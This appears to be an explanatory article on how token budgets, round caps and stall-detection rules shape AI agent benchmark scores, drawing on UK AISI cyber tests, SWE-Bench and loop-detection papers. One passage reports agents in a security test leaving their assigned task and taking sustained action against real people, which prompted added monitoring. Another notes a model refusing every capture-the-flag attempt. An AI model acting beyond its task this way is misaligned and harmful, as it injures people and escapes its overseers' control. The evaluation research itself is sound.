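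The team added UK AISI's earlier results from The Last Ones and 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent exploits a security weakness to find hidden text. This brought the total to twelve models, although no benchmark covers more than ten.

Each agent attempted each task five times under each of two conditions. Without feedback, the harness confirmed only that it had saved each submitted answer. With feedback, it reported whether the answer was correct and ended the run at the first correct one. The agent could submit up to 999 answers in either condition. The two security benchmarks used only the condition with feedback.

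The token caps ranged from 5 million for HLE to 100 million for The Last Ones. To let runs continue that long, the harness summarised older rounds whenever the transcript passed 130,000 tokens.

A run on a pass-or-fail task counted as solved if any of its answers was correct. This can inflate the score of an agent without feedback, which may find the right answer and then replace it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues graded only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks.

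### Most published tests don't state their limits

McFadyen and colleagues describe their budgets as one to three orders of magnitude above the published defaults. But most evaluators don't publish their defaults. The team searched 61 sources, including benchmark papers, developers' reports and leaderboards, which together describe 89 test setups. Of these sources, 93% gave no round cap, 69% no token budget, 77% no time limit and 93% no cost cap.

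The 93% for round caps looks worse than it is, because a test with a time limit may not need a round cap. It is more worrying that about 36 of the 60 sources in the paper's list give no limit of any kind. Their readers can't tell whether a low score means the model couldn't do the task or ran out of budget. Some of the sources are short product announcements, so the limits may appear elsewhere.

Even when evaluators stated a limit, they often did not give it in tokens. Terminal-Bench sets a time limit in minutes, and tests on SWE-Bench Pro typically allow 50 to 250 rounds. The team therefore checked how many tokens its own agents had used when they reached the point where the published limit would have stopped them. The totals ranged from 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens for Terminal-Bench and from 0.5 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. The new budgets are at least ten times the lower figures, but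 only 1.4 times the upper figure for Terminal-Bench and 1.9 times the upper figure for SWE-Bench Pro.

### Where more tokens still helped

The table shows how much the average score rose between the usual budget and the study's cap. Where the usual budget is a range, it uses the upper end. The budgets grew by very different factors, so the last column converts each gain to a common scale:

gain per tenfold increase = gain / log₁₀(study's cap / usual budget).

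| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's cap (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain of 1.3 points on Terminal-Bench came with a budget increase of only 37%. Relative to that increase, the gain is almost as large as on FrontierMath, so its small size is weak evidence that agents there already have all the tokens they can use. The upper end of the range reflects the longest time limit, 3.3 hours, but the median task allows 15 minutes, so the usual budget for most tasks is closer to the lower end. UK AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved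 performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only twelve of its problems. A single problem is worth 8.3 points.

McFadyen and colleagues also measured how fast scores were rising at the cap. They took the gain from the last doubling of the budget and counted a model as levelled off if that gain was equivalent to less than one point per tenfold increase in budget. By this standard, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten tested on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual budget. On HLE without feedback, five of the six levelled off between the usual budget and the cap.

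An agent's performance can stop improving with larger token budgets for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, performance levelled off for both the oldest and the newest of five models. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had apparently reached the limit of its ability, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, already completed most of the attack.

### Why a fixed cap hides progress

Evaluators often express an agent's ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given probability. UK AISI estimates that, for the strongest models on its capture-the-flag tasks, the 80% horizon rises from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

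The estimate is so sensitive because longer tasks need more tokens. Even in the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, token use grew roughly in proportion to human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a strong model's horizon.

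UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) nevertheless uses the 2.5-million-token cap for its long-term trend. The cap keeps results comparable over time, and without it the newest models solve so many tasks that their horizon can't be calculated. The longest task in the suite at that time took a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate goes beyond what the tasks can directly test.

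A fixed cap affects some models more than others. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. On all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, newer models solved more tasks, counting only those solved in at least two runs. They also solved such tasks more consistently on five of the six benchmarks and with fewer output tokens on four. Many of the additional tasks are hard, so a small budget may hide newer models' ability to solve them. For models from the past year, UK AISI's estimated trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

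Low caps looked safe with older models. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that many models levelled off quickly and extra budget mostly added cost, until this changed with models released from November 2025 onwards. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) raised the cap for an agent based on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder from 10 rounds to 30. Its success rate rose, but each additional round helped less than the one before. Some runs got stuck on the same command, and Wei and colleagues note that more rounds alone can hardly fix this.

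According to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models have since solved the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

### One long run or ten short ones

An evaluator can also use a large token budget for restarts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run with the full budget to ten runs with a tenth of the budget each, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On HLE, splitting the budget raised the share of solved questions from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, it made little difference on average (62.5% compared with 65.3%), and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs.

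A restart frees an agent from any loop it was in but discards everything the agent has learned. The comparison also assumes that someone can recognise the one correct answer among ten. An attacker often can, because it is usually obvious whether a break-in worked. A low cap on each run therefore gives little reassurance about an attacker who can try again, unless failed attempts lock accounts or alert the defenders.

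### A guard against repeated answers

A loop can use more tokens when the budget is large. In the runs without feedback, the agent had no way to declare itself finished, because the harness responded to every submission by prompting it to refine the answer or try something else. If the transcript is 100,000 tokens long and the agent keeps submitting the same answer, 300 submissions use 30 million tokens.

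McFadyen and colleagues therefore added a *repetition guard*. When an agent submits at least three answers in a row without running any commands in between, a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, judges whether the answers all mean the same thing. If they do, the harness ends the run. On FrontierMath, where agents often calculate between answers, the guard also compares answers separated by other work.

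The table shows how often the guard ended a run and how often the agent used up its budget. The remaining runs with feedback ended with a correct answer.

| Benchmark | Guard, no feedback | Out of budget, no feedback | Guard, with feedback | Out of budget, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 94.2% | 5.8% | 30.3% | 5.0% |
| HealthBench | 100.0% | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| HLE | 98.1% | 1.9% | 46.2% | 4.2% |
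| SWE-Bench Pro | 92.1% | 7.9% | 31.0% | 0.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.5% | 34.5% | 21.0% | 13.2% |

Without feedback, the guard often ended runs that were already finished, because an agent that has solved the task and keeps its answer also submits it three times. The high figures without feedback therefore don't mean that nearly every agent was stuck. With feedback, a run ended by the guard is better evidence of a loop, because the agent repeated an answer that the harness had just marked as wrong. HealthBench is an exception, since it gives partial credit and no answer ever earned full marks. On SWE-Bench Pro, the guard ended nearly all failed runs with feedback.

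The guard also makes the study's results on large budgets harder to interpret. Only 0.3% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs with feedback used all 30 million tokens, so with the guard in place, a higher cap could have changed the outcome of at most that share. The flat curve might reflect the agents' limits, or the guard might have stopped some agents that would later have tried something else. To find out which, the team would have had to let a sample of the repeating runs continue. McFadyen and colleagues accept that the weak gains may result from their setup, and that the guard may be stricter on some benchmarks than on others.

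The guard misses most debugging loops. On Terminal-Bench, an agent that runs one command between identical submissions never triggers it, and neither does an agent that keeps editing and testing without submitting. Such runs continue to the token cap, which may be one reason so many Terminal-Bench runs exhausted their budget.

### Two ways to fail in the joint testing exercise

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests that looked more closely at what happens before the cap. A network of government institutes ran the tests, and its participants include Singapore, Japan, Canada, Kenya and the European Commission. UK AISI led the cybersecurity part. It tested two openly released models, called Model E and Model F in the report, on 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks from Cybench and 79 easier tasks from Intercode. Each model attempted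 each task ten times, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per run.

The researchers searched the transcripts for two signs of a loop:

- **Repetitive action.** The agent calls the same tool with exactly the same arguments in at least three consecutive rounds.
- **Stagnant reasoning.** The agent's reasoning in two consecutive rounds is more than 75% similar by the Jaccard measure, which divides the number of items the two texts share (usually words) by the number of different items in both together. If two texts share 18 words and contain 20 different words between them, they are 90% similar.

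| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with repetitive action | 28.9% | 12.4% |
| Runs with stagnant reasoning | 55.3% | 3.6% |
| Failed Cybench runs that hit the token cap | about 81% | 19% |
| Failed runs in which the agent gave up | under 10% | about 40% |

Model E mostly kept going until the cap stopped it, while Model F often gave up. Model E's persistence helped it little on the harder benchmark. In one set of Cybench runs, Model E solved 10.5% of attempts and Model F solved 8.2%. At these rates, roughly 290 of Model E's 400 attempts must have failed at the cap, using more than 700 million tokens in total.

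Both measures can misclassify a run. The repetitive action measure ignores the tool's result. The report's example is an agent that entered "HEAD NORTH" three times, which may be how to travel three squares north in a game with a map. The stagnant reasoning measure misses a semantic loop if the agent rephrases its idea each time.

The example of stagnant reasoning is an agent that tried to give up but could not. In both round 71 and round 72, it wrote, "I am giving up. The system is consistently unresponsive to tool calls." Each time, its text included a call to the tool for giving up, but the run continued. The harness may have failed to recognise the call, as happened with dozens of tool calls in *AGIBenchmark*. If so, the agent's decision to stop was sensible, and the harness caused the loop.

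Faults in the tests caused other failures. A keyword search found signs of a problem with the environment, such as a missing file or a timeout, in 13% of Model E's failed runs and 40% of Model F's. The instructions for one task were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed the Python tool but still listed it in the instructions. Token use on Intercode rose by 604 million for Model E and 372 million for Model F, although the agents could still run Python through the command line.

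### Simulating a smaller budget from finished runs

Seah and colleagues also calculated how the agents would have scored with other token limits, using existing runs with limits of 2.5 and 5 million tokens. A run counts as a success at a simulated limit *L* only if it originally succeeded and used no more than *L* tokens in total. For example, if three runs succeeded after 100,000, 400,000 and 3 million tokens and a fourth failed, the success rate is 50% at a limit of 500,000 and 75% at 4 million.

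On Intercode, Model F had passed 50% by 125,000 tokens. Both models reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens on both benchmarks. Model E often hit the actual limit of 2.5 million tokens, but doubling it to 5 million gained the model almost nothing on Cybench, so hitting a cap often is poor evidence that an agent needs a higher one.

The method takes little compute, but it assumes that an agent would behave the same way under the lower limit, and Qwen3-8B did not in the memory experiment described earlier. The method also counts all the tokens in a run, so an agent that found the solution after 100,000 tokens and spent another 200,000 checking it is counted as failing at a simulated limit of 200,000. McFadyen and colleagues avoid this by recording the token count at the first correct answer.

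Another problem with pooling the two sets of runs is that a run stopped at 2.5 million tokens counts as a failure at 5 million, although nobody knows how it would have ended. If there were 100 runs with each limit, and ten in each group needed between 2.5 and 5 million tokens to succeed, the true success rate would rise by 10 points over that range. The pooled curve would rise by only 5, because the runs with the lower limit would be stopped before they could succeed. Pooling therefore causes part of the flattening at the end of the simulated curve. The direct comparison between the two real limits avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion for these models.

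The simulated curve, like a survival curve, ends at the largest token budget in the data. Runs limited to 2.5 million tokens therefore could not have shown that UK AISI's agents would solve some tasks only after 10 million.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) ran DeepSeek v4 Flash on Cybench with a cap of $2.10 per run, then calculated what its score would have been with a cap of $0.80. The success rate was 86.4% with the full budget and 76.1% with the smaller one. The agents did not know their cost budget, so a real $0.80 cap would probably have given a similar result.

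### When a larger budget is worth the cost

A single long run is affordable. With a limit of 50 million tokens, UK AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for any run. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks cost about $3,550 per model. But each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size requires a budget twice as large. If the pattern held, repeating the gain from the 20-fold increase between 2.5 million and 50 million tokens would take 1 billion tokens per run.

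Irregular, a company that tested agents alongside UK AISI, proposes choosing a budget by *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Cost per success is high with a very small budget because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mainly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. In the DeepSeek example, each additional success under the higher cap cost about four and a half times as much as the average success under the lower one.

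Aiming for the lowest cost per success makes sense for a company that wants to use an agent economically, but it is poorly suited to safety tests, which are meant to find rare and expensive successes. Agents solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, and an attacker after something valuable might be willing to pay for those successes.

A larger budget doesn't always tell evaluators much more about a model, even in security work. Kassianik and colleagues also had DeepSeek v4 Flash investigate simulated attacks from the defender's side. When they doubled its cost cap from $2.10 to $4.20, its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%, while its tool calls rose by 11%. A larger budget also can't show how well a model would do on tasks it refuses. Claude Fable 5 scored zero on Cybench because it refused every attempt before calling any tools.

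Long tests of dangerous abilities also need supervision. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents in one of the institute's security tests went outside their assigned task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk tests and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work.

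Seah and colleagues recommend testing a comparable model first, then setting the cap beyond its point of diminishing returns. But the two oldest models in McFadyen and colleagues' study levelled off early on FrontierMath, so a cap based on them would have been too low for most of their successors. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviews finished runs to see whether the model had enough tokens, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. UK AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each model, the point at which more tokens no longer increase the range of tasks the model can solve.

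## Stopping a stuck run early instead of at a fixed round

A fixed cap has to allow enough rounds for slow agents that will eventually succeed, and a stuck agent can use up just as many. To avoid this waste, developers have tried tighter limits with an extension for agents that reach them, and rules triggered by a lack of progress.

### Limits derived from earlier runs

Gao and Peng (2025), in *More with Less*, tested tighter limits on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They used Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 4.1 in the same harness, TRAE Agent, and compared three strategies:

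- **No limit.** The run continues until the agent calls a tool to declare itself finished.
- **Fixed limit with reminders.** After every tool result, the harness adds a message with the number of rounds left, and it stops the run when none remain.
- **One extension.** The agent starts with a low limit and the same reminders. If it runs out before finishing, the harness grants extra rounds once and announces them.

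Each model's limits were the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of its run lengths when it had no limit. For Claude 4 Sonnet, these were 44, 52 and about 64 rounds. With the extension, a run might start with 44 rounds and receive another 8. Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs were shorter, so its limits were about 19, 28 and 44 rounds.

The table shows the number of tasks solved out of 100 and the total cost.

| Limit | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 4.1 |
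|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75, $585 | 63, $408 | 62, $322 |
| 25th percentile | 60, $313 | 26, $51 | 49, $120 |
| 50th percentile | 63, $384 | 52, $82 | 57, $163 |
| 75th percentile | 71, $447 | 65, $129 | 57, $198 |
| 25th, extended to 50th | 64, $324 | 55, $78 | 57, $123 |
| 50th, extended to 75th | 70, $387 | 64, $98 | 59, $174 |

Among the fixed limits, Gao and Peng recommend the 75th percentile, which cut costs by 24% to 68% and changed the number of solved tasks by between −5 and +2. They ran each task only once per setting, so differences of a few tasks could easily be chance. The harm at the 25th percentile is much too large to be chance. With that limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no patch on 63 tasks.

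Most of Gemini's saving came from a few very long runs. The 75th-percentile limit cut its total rounds by 28% but its cost by 68%, because the last rounds of a long run are the most expensive and Google charged twice as much for input once a prompt passed 200,000 tokens.

These savings would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because Gao and Peng switched off prompt caching, the discount providers give on text a model has recently processed. *TurnCost* (2026) reports that ignoring this discount overstates the cost of an agent's run about sevenfold on average when caching works nearly perfectly. The number of rounds would still matter, since in the same paper it accounts for 84% of the variation in the logarithm of run cost, compared with 4% for the length of tool results.

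Finding the percentiles also required unlimited runs that cost $1,315 in total, so the method saves money only if the developer reuses the limits. Gao and Peng applied the limits to the same 100 tasks they came from, which a developer facing new tasks can't do. *EET* (2026), a later method for ending runs early, used the extension strategy as a baseline and took the percentiles from runs on SWE-bench Lite. Limits borrowed this way will be too tight if the new tasks are harder.

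### Why an extension saves money

In all six comparisons, the extension cost 6% to 24% less than a fixed limit with the same maximum, and agents solved about as many tasks. Gao and Peng attribute the savings to giving extra rounds only to the tasks that need them. But an agent under a fixed limit can also finish before using all its rounds. Claude 4 Sonnet could use up to 64 rounds under both rules, so if it had worked the same way under both, each run would have ended in the same round and cost the same.

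The saving therefore probably comes from the reminders. An agent whose countdown starts at 52 seems to finish sooner than one whose countdown starts at 64, even though both can eventually get 64 rounds.

Other figures suggest that reminders change how agents work. Gao and Peng went back to the unlimited runs and counted every success that had taken longer than a given limit as a failure. With the limit at the 25th percentile, this left Claude 4 Sonnet with 24 solved tasks, compared with 60 when it worked under the same limit with reminders. At the 75th percentile, it solved 63 and 71. The calculation somewhat exaggerates the difference because it assumes that a stopped agent leaves nothing behind, when it may already have edited the right file. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) similarly reports that, in a harness with a cap of 120 commands, agents without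 a running count of the commands used tended to spend the whole budget exploring and submit nothing.

Gao and Peng also suggest that a limit can keep an agent from getting lost. On one task from the mathematics library SymPy, Gemini 2.5 Pro without a limit misread an error message, rewrote the same method repeatedly and failed after 82 rounds. With a limit, it solved the task in 35. They repeated each setting ten times, and the agent succeeded eight times with the limit and four times without it. The difference is encouraging, but it could be chance with so few runs.

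### How many repairs are worth paying for

A developer can also limit the number of repairs rather than rounds. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) studied programs that have a model write code or tests, check the result automatically and return any errors to the model for another try. The researchers allowed up to ten repairs, used three inexpensive models and recorded how many tasks were complete after each repair. The table shows the average increase in completed tasks over the previous step for four of the six setups.

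| Setup | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 | Repair 5 | Repair 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat, writing tests | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| INTERVENOR, writing code | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| LDB, translating code | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests withheld at first | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

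Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the first three or four repairs bring most of the benefit and that gains are close to zero soon after the fifth to seventh. Multiplying the increases suggests that a limit of three repairs would keep roughly 96% of the eventual gain with LDB, 77% with plain chat, and only two thirds with INTERVENOR, although the whole gain is small there. Allowing a fourth repair raises the plain chat figure to roughly 88%.

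In the version of OpenCodeInterpreter with the 871% increase, the model had no information about what the tests required until it received the errors from its first attempt, so the increase has little to do with persistence. When the tests were in the original prompt, the first repair added only 4.6%.

These limits don't transfer directly to agents. A repair in the study is one new answer from the model, usually to a small programming exercise, whereas an agent may need twenty rounds of reading before its next repair. If an agent keeps reading without attempting a repair, a limit of four repairs would not end its run.

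### Rules that compare states and calls

A stall rule needs some sign that a run is going nowhere. *TIDE* (2026) treats a run as a path through a graph whose nodes are the states of the environment and whose arrows are the agent's actions. A *cycle* is a stretch that leaves a state and returns to exactly the same one without passing through any other state twice. An action that changes nothing is also a cycle. One cycle is harmless, since an agent has to back out of a dead end somehow. A cycle counts as a *loop* only if it repeats the cycle immediately before it, with the same actions and states. The measure is then

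loop ratio = actions spent in loops / all actions.

Suppose an agent makes four useful actions, then applies and undoes the same edit three times in a row. The first edit and undo form an ordinary cycle. The four actions that repeat them are loops, so the loop ratio is 4 out of 10, or 40%.

*TIDE* calculates this ratio after the run to diagnose it, not to decide when to stop it. On FrozenLake, a puzzle about crossing ice without falling into a hole, the ratio was 32.0% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 0.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2. An agent can have a low ratio and still fail most of its tasks. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct spent 0.9% of its actions in loops but completed only 16.4% of the tasks.

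*Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma et al., 2026) uses repeated states to trigger an intervention during the run. The agent normally acts through Jev, a fast, cheap model that picks from a list of permitted actions without writing any reasoning. If Jev chooses an action that it has already taken twice in the same state, the harness blocks the action and a full language model chooses the next two actions before Jev takes over again.

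In one ALFWorld run, Jev had to put a cooled tomato in the microwave. It put the tomato in without cooling it, then repeatedly opened, closed and examined the microwave. When Jev tried to examine the microwave for the third time in the same state, the stronger model took over, opened the door and removed the tomato. Jev finished the task at step 34. On its own, Jev reached the cap of 100 actions.

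The table shows success rates on three kinds of text game. The rows with a stronger model are averages over seven models.

| | ALFWorld | MapReader (navigation) | TextWorld (cooking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| Jev, repeats blocked | 88.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Jev, stronger model steps in | 98.6% | 99.1% | 84.1% |
| Stronger model throughout | 98.8% | 99.7% | 94.3% |

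Using the stronger model only when needed cost 31% to 71% less on average than using it throughout, depending on the game. Blocking repeats by making Jev take its next-best action also helped, although warnings and blocked commands had not helped in the SWE-smith experiment. Jev chooses from a list of permitted actions, so its next-best action may be useful more often than a coding agent's next command. On MapReader, blocking reduced excess repeats from 5,462 to 42 but still left 38% of tasks unsolved. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stepped in, 282 excess repeats remained, but only 3% of tasks failed.

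The timing of the help also seems to matter. When GLM-5.3 stepped in at random moments and took about as many actions in total, success on MapReader was 74%, compared with 99% when repetition triggered the help. The random version handed over one action at a time instead of two, which may explain part of the difference.

The rule can't help when the decisive mistake happens before any repetition. With GPT-6 Astra as the stronger model, 17 of 100 cooking games failed, all after Jev did something irreversible, such as ruining an ingredient.

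Guo, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *RADAgent*, detect loops by comparing only tool calls. Their agent uses an open-weight model to carry out a 16-step genetics workflow, with a cap of 200 tool calls per step. When the agent repeats an identical call, the harness prompts it to stop using tools and write the status summary that each step requires. This happened 14 times. The loop ended in 12 cases and continued to the cap in the other two.

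Four of the 12 steps still failed after their loops ended. For the other eight, a summary was probably the right response because the work was already done. A separate check of the output files found six cases in which the agent had used all 200 calls on a step whose files were complete. Guo and colleagues did not compare these results with real runs in which the detector was off, so some of the 12 loops might have ended without it.

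### A cheap check, then a second model

Repeated errors are a poor trigger for stopping a coding agent early, because they are also common in successful runs. In *TokenEconomizer*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 60 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench tasks. They took the first error line from each failing output, removed numbers, memory addresses and file paths, and checked whether the same line had appeared earlier in the run. They found a repeated line in 9 of the 10 failed runs, but also in 36 of the 50 successful ones, so a rule that stopped runs at the first repeated error would have stopped 72% of the successes.

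The invoice example from the beginning shows how this happens. The first test failed with a total of 100.00 and the second with 850.00. With the numbers removed, the two error messages are identical, even though the agent had added the missing tax and was two rounds from success.

Li and colleagues therefore use repetition only as a reason to look more closely. Their controller also calculates a typical length for each software project from the agent's earlier successes:

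*B* = 1.25 × the 90th percentile of the lengths of successful runs.

If 90% of the successful runs ended within 40 rounds, *B* is 50. The controller then works in stages:

1. After each tool call, a simple program checks for repeated errors, a high density of errors or a run longer than *B*. This costs no tokens.
2. If it finds one of these signs, a language model reads a summary of the last 24 actions and decides whether the agent is stuck. The harness consults this judge at most once every five rounds, and less often after it has found the agent productive.
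3. If the judge is at least 70% confident that the agent is stuck, the harness sends the agent a description of what it has been repeating and asks for a different approach.
4. If the pattern returns and the judge again finds the agent stuck, the harness stops the run.

The judge also can't prevent a forced stop at 2.5 × *B*. This stop applies only if the agent has edited either the same file at least four times or at least three different files, it has received at least six error outputs, and at least 20% of its failing outputs repeat an earlier error.

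In one run on Sphinx, a documentation tool, the agent had edited the same file 11 times in 18 rounds without running a test. The judge classified the run as stuck with a confidence of 0.72, barely above the threshold. After the redirect, the agent ran the tests and finished in 31 rounds, compared with 42 without the controller.

Used alone on 277 tasks, this guard cut costs by 7.1% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.4% with Claude Opus 4.8, after counting the cost of the judge. It had no clear overall effect on success, which rose from 74.7% to 76.2% with Sonnet and fell from 74.0% to 72.6% with Opus. The guard stopped only about 3% to 4% of runs, so it could not have prevented many successes. Gao and Peng's limits saved far more but lost more successes in several settings. Their cost figures also ignore caching, which Li and colleagues include.

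A learned limit can also reinforce itself. A run that the guard stops can't become a long success, so *B* never rises to allow for similar runs. In the xarray project, *B* was 10.25 rounds when the forced stop ended a run. That run would probably have failed anyway, since the agent without the controller failed the same task after 32 rounds. On another task, such a low limit could cut off a slow agent that would have succeeded.

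### A false alarm and a miss

Suppose an agent has started a database that takes a few minutes to load, and it keeps running a test that needs the database:

```
round 21   run the test    connection refused
round 22   run the test    connection refused
round 23   run the test    connection refused
round 24   run the test    1 passed
```

The agent is right to wait, but rounds 21 to 23 are an exact loop. The OpenHands detector, which allows three repetitions of an error, would report the agent as stuck just before the test passes. *RADAgent*'s rule would require a summary, and the agent would report a failure that was about to resolve itself. Under the rule from *Stop Going in Circles*, a stronger model would take over in round 23, which costs little if that model also waits. *TokenEconomizer*'s judge might recognise the refused connection as a reason to wait. If it didn't, the agent would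 first receive a redirect, and the next test would pass.

Text games largely avoid this problem because nothing in them changes until the agent acts. On a real computer, the same command can succeed a minute later. Some of *RADAgent*'s alarms may have been false for this reason. Five of the 14 occurred in a step that matches DNA fragments to a reference genome, a long job that the agent sometimes starts in the background and then checks repeatedly. A harness could reduce such alarms by giving the agent a tool that waits for a job to finish in a single call.

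The opposite error occurs in a semantic loop. Here the agent has become convinced that the invoice program is loading an old copy of its code:

```
round 31   delete the cached files             done
round 32   print the path of the loaded file   correct path
round 33   reinstall the program               done
round 34   compare the two copies              identical
```

The real fault is still the tax rate. No call occurs twice, so neither *RADAgent* nor the loop ratio detects anything. No command fails either, so *TokenEconomizer* finds no repeated error and consults its judge only after the run has passed *B*. The judge may then see a series of new ideas and spare the agent, because its instructions favor sparing any agent that shows signs of progress. The forced stop requires six error outputs, so it never applies, and the run would continue to the ordinary cap.

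A lower threshold would catch more stuck runs, but it would also stop more agents that are waiting or retrying for good reason. Redirecting an agent before stopping it makes false alarms less harmful, but it doesn't catch more stuck runs.

### When the stopping rule becomes part of the test

For a company that pays for an agent's work, a stall rule is worth using if it saves more than it loses. In an evaluation, the rule also changes what the score measures, which is now the agent and the rule together.

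Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues (2025), in *VideoGameBench*, tested whether models can complete video games from the 1990s from images of the screen. The benchmark's official cap is 20 times the length of a recorded human playthrough, or about 226 hours for Pokémon Crystal, and an agent that loses may start again. That was too expensive for the researchers' own experiments, so they ended a run much earlier if the agent

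- quit the game or locked it up,
- lost all its lives, or lost more than three times in the same place,
- saw exactly the same screen for more than 100 steps,
- lost without damaging any enemy, or
- spent $30, about 2,000 steps, without reaching a new checkpoint.

The $30 rule was mainly for loops that the other rules don't catch, such as when an agent in Doom II keeps walking between the same places, so its screen keeps changing. In Civilization, the only checkpoint is winning the game, so the rule works as a simple cost cap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's run there cost exactly $30.00, and a cheaper model could take many more steps for the same money.

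The best models completed 0.48% of the benchmark on average. Under the official cap, they could have restarted after losing all their lives, and it's unclear from the published runs whether that would have helped. A later model that plays for the full 226 hours will have far more chances, so its score won't be directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues also applied the stopping criteria by hand, and some runs continued slightly too long. They observed no effect on the results, but another team might stop the same run at a different point.

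Rules that redirect an agent change the test even more. Yu and colleagues also tried their method with Laya, a small decision model that solved none of the MapReader tasks alone. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash intervening, Laya solved 88%. The combination made 1,763 requests to DeepSeek, slightly more than the 1,740 that DeepSeek needed to solve 98% by itself. The 88% is therefore almost no evidence of Laya's own ability.

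The same stall rule may also treat two agents unequally, since one that often polls slow jobs will trigger more false alarms. Runs stopped by the rule can't count as ordinary censored observations either, because the rule selects them for looking stuck. The same applies to runs that the UK institute's repetition guard ended.

An evaluator can measure the effect of a stopping rule by having the harness record when the rule would have stopped each run, while letting the run continue to the fixed cap. If the rule would have stopped 30 of 100 runs and 6 of those go on to succeed, it would have prevented six successes. It would also have avoided all the rounds after each recorded stop. The scores stay comparable with earlier ones at the same cap. This method doesn't work for redirects, which change what the agent does next, so the evaluator has to run the tasks both with and without them.
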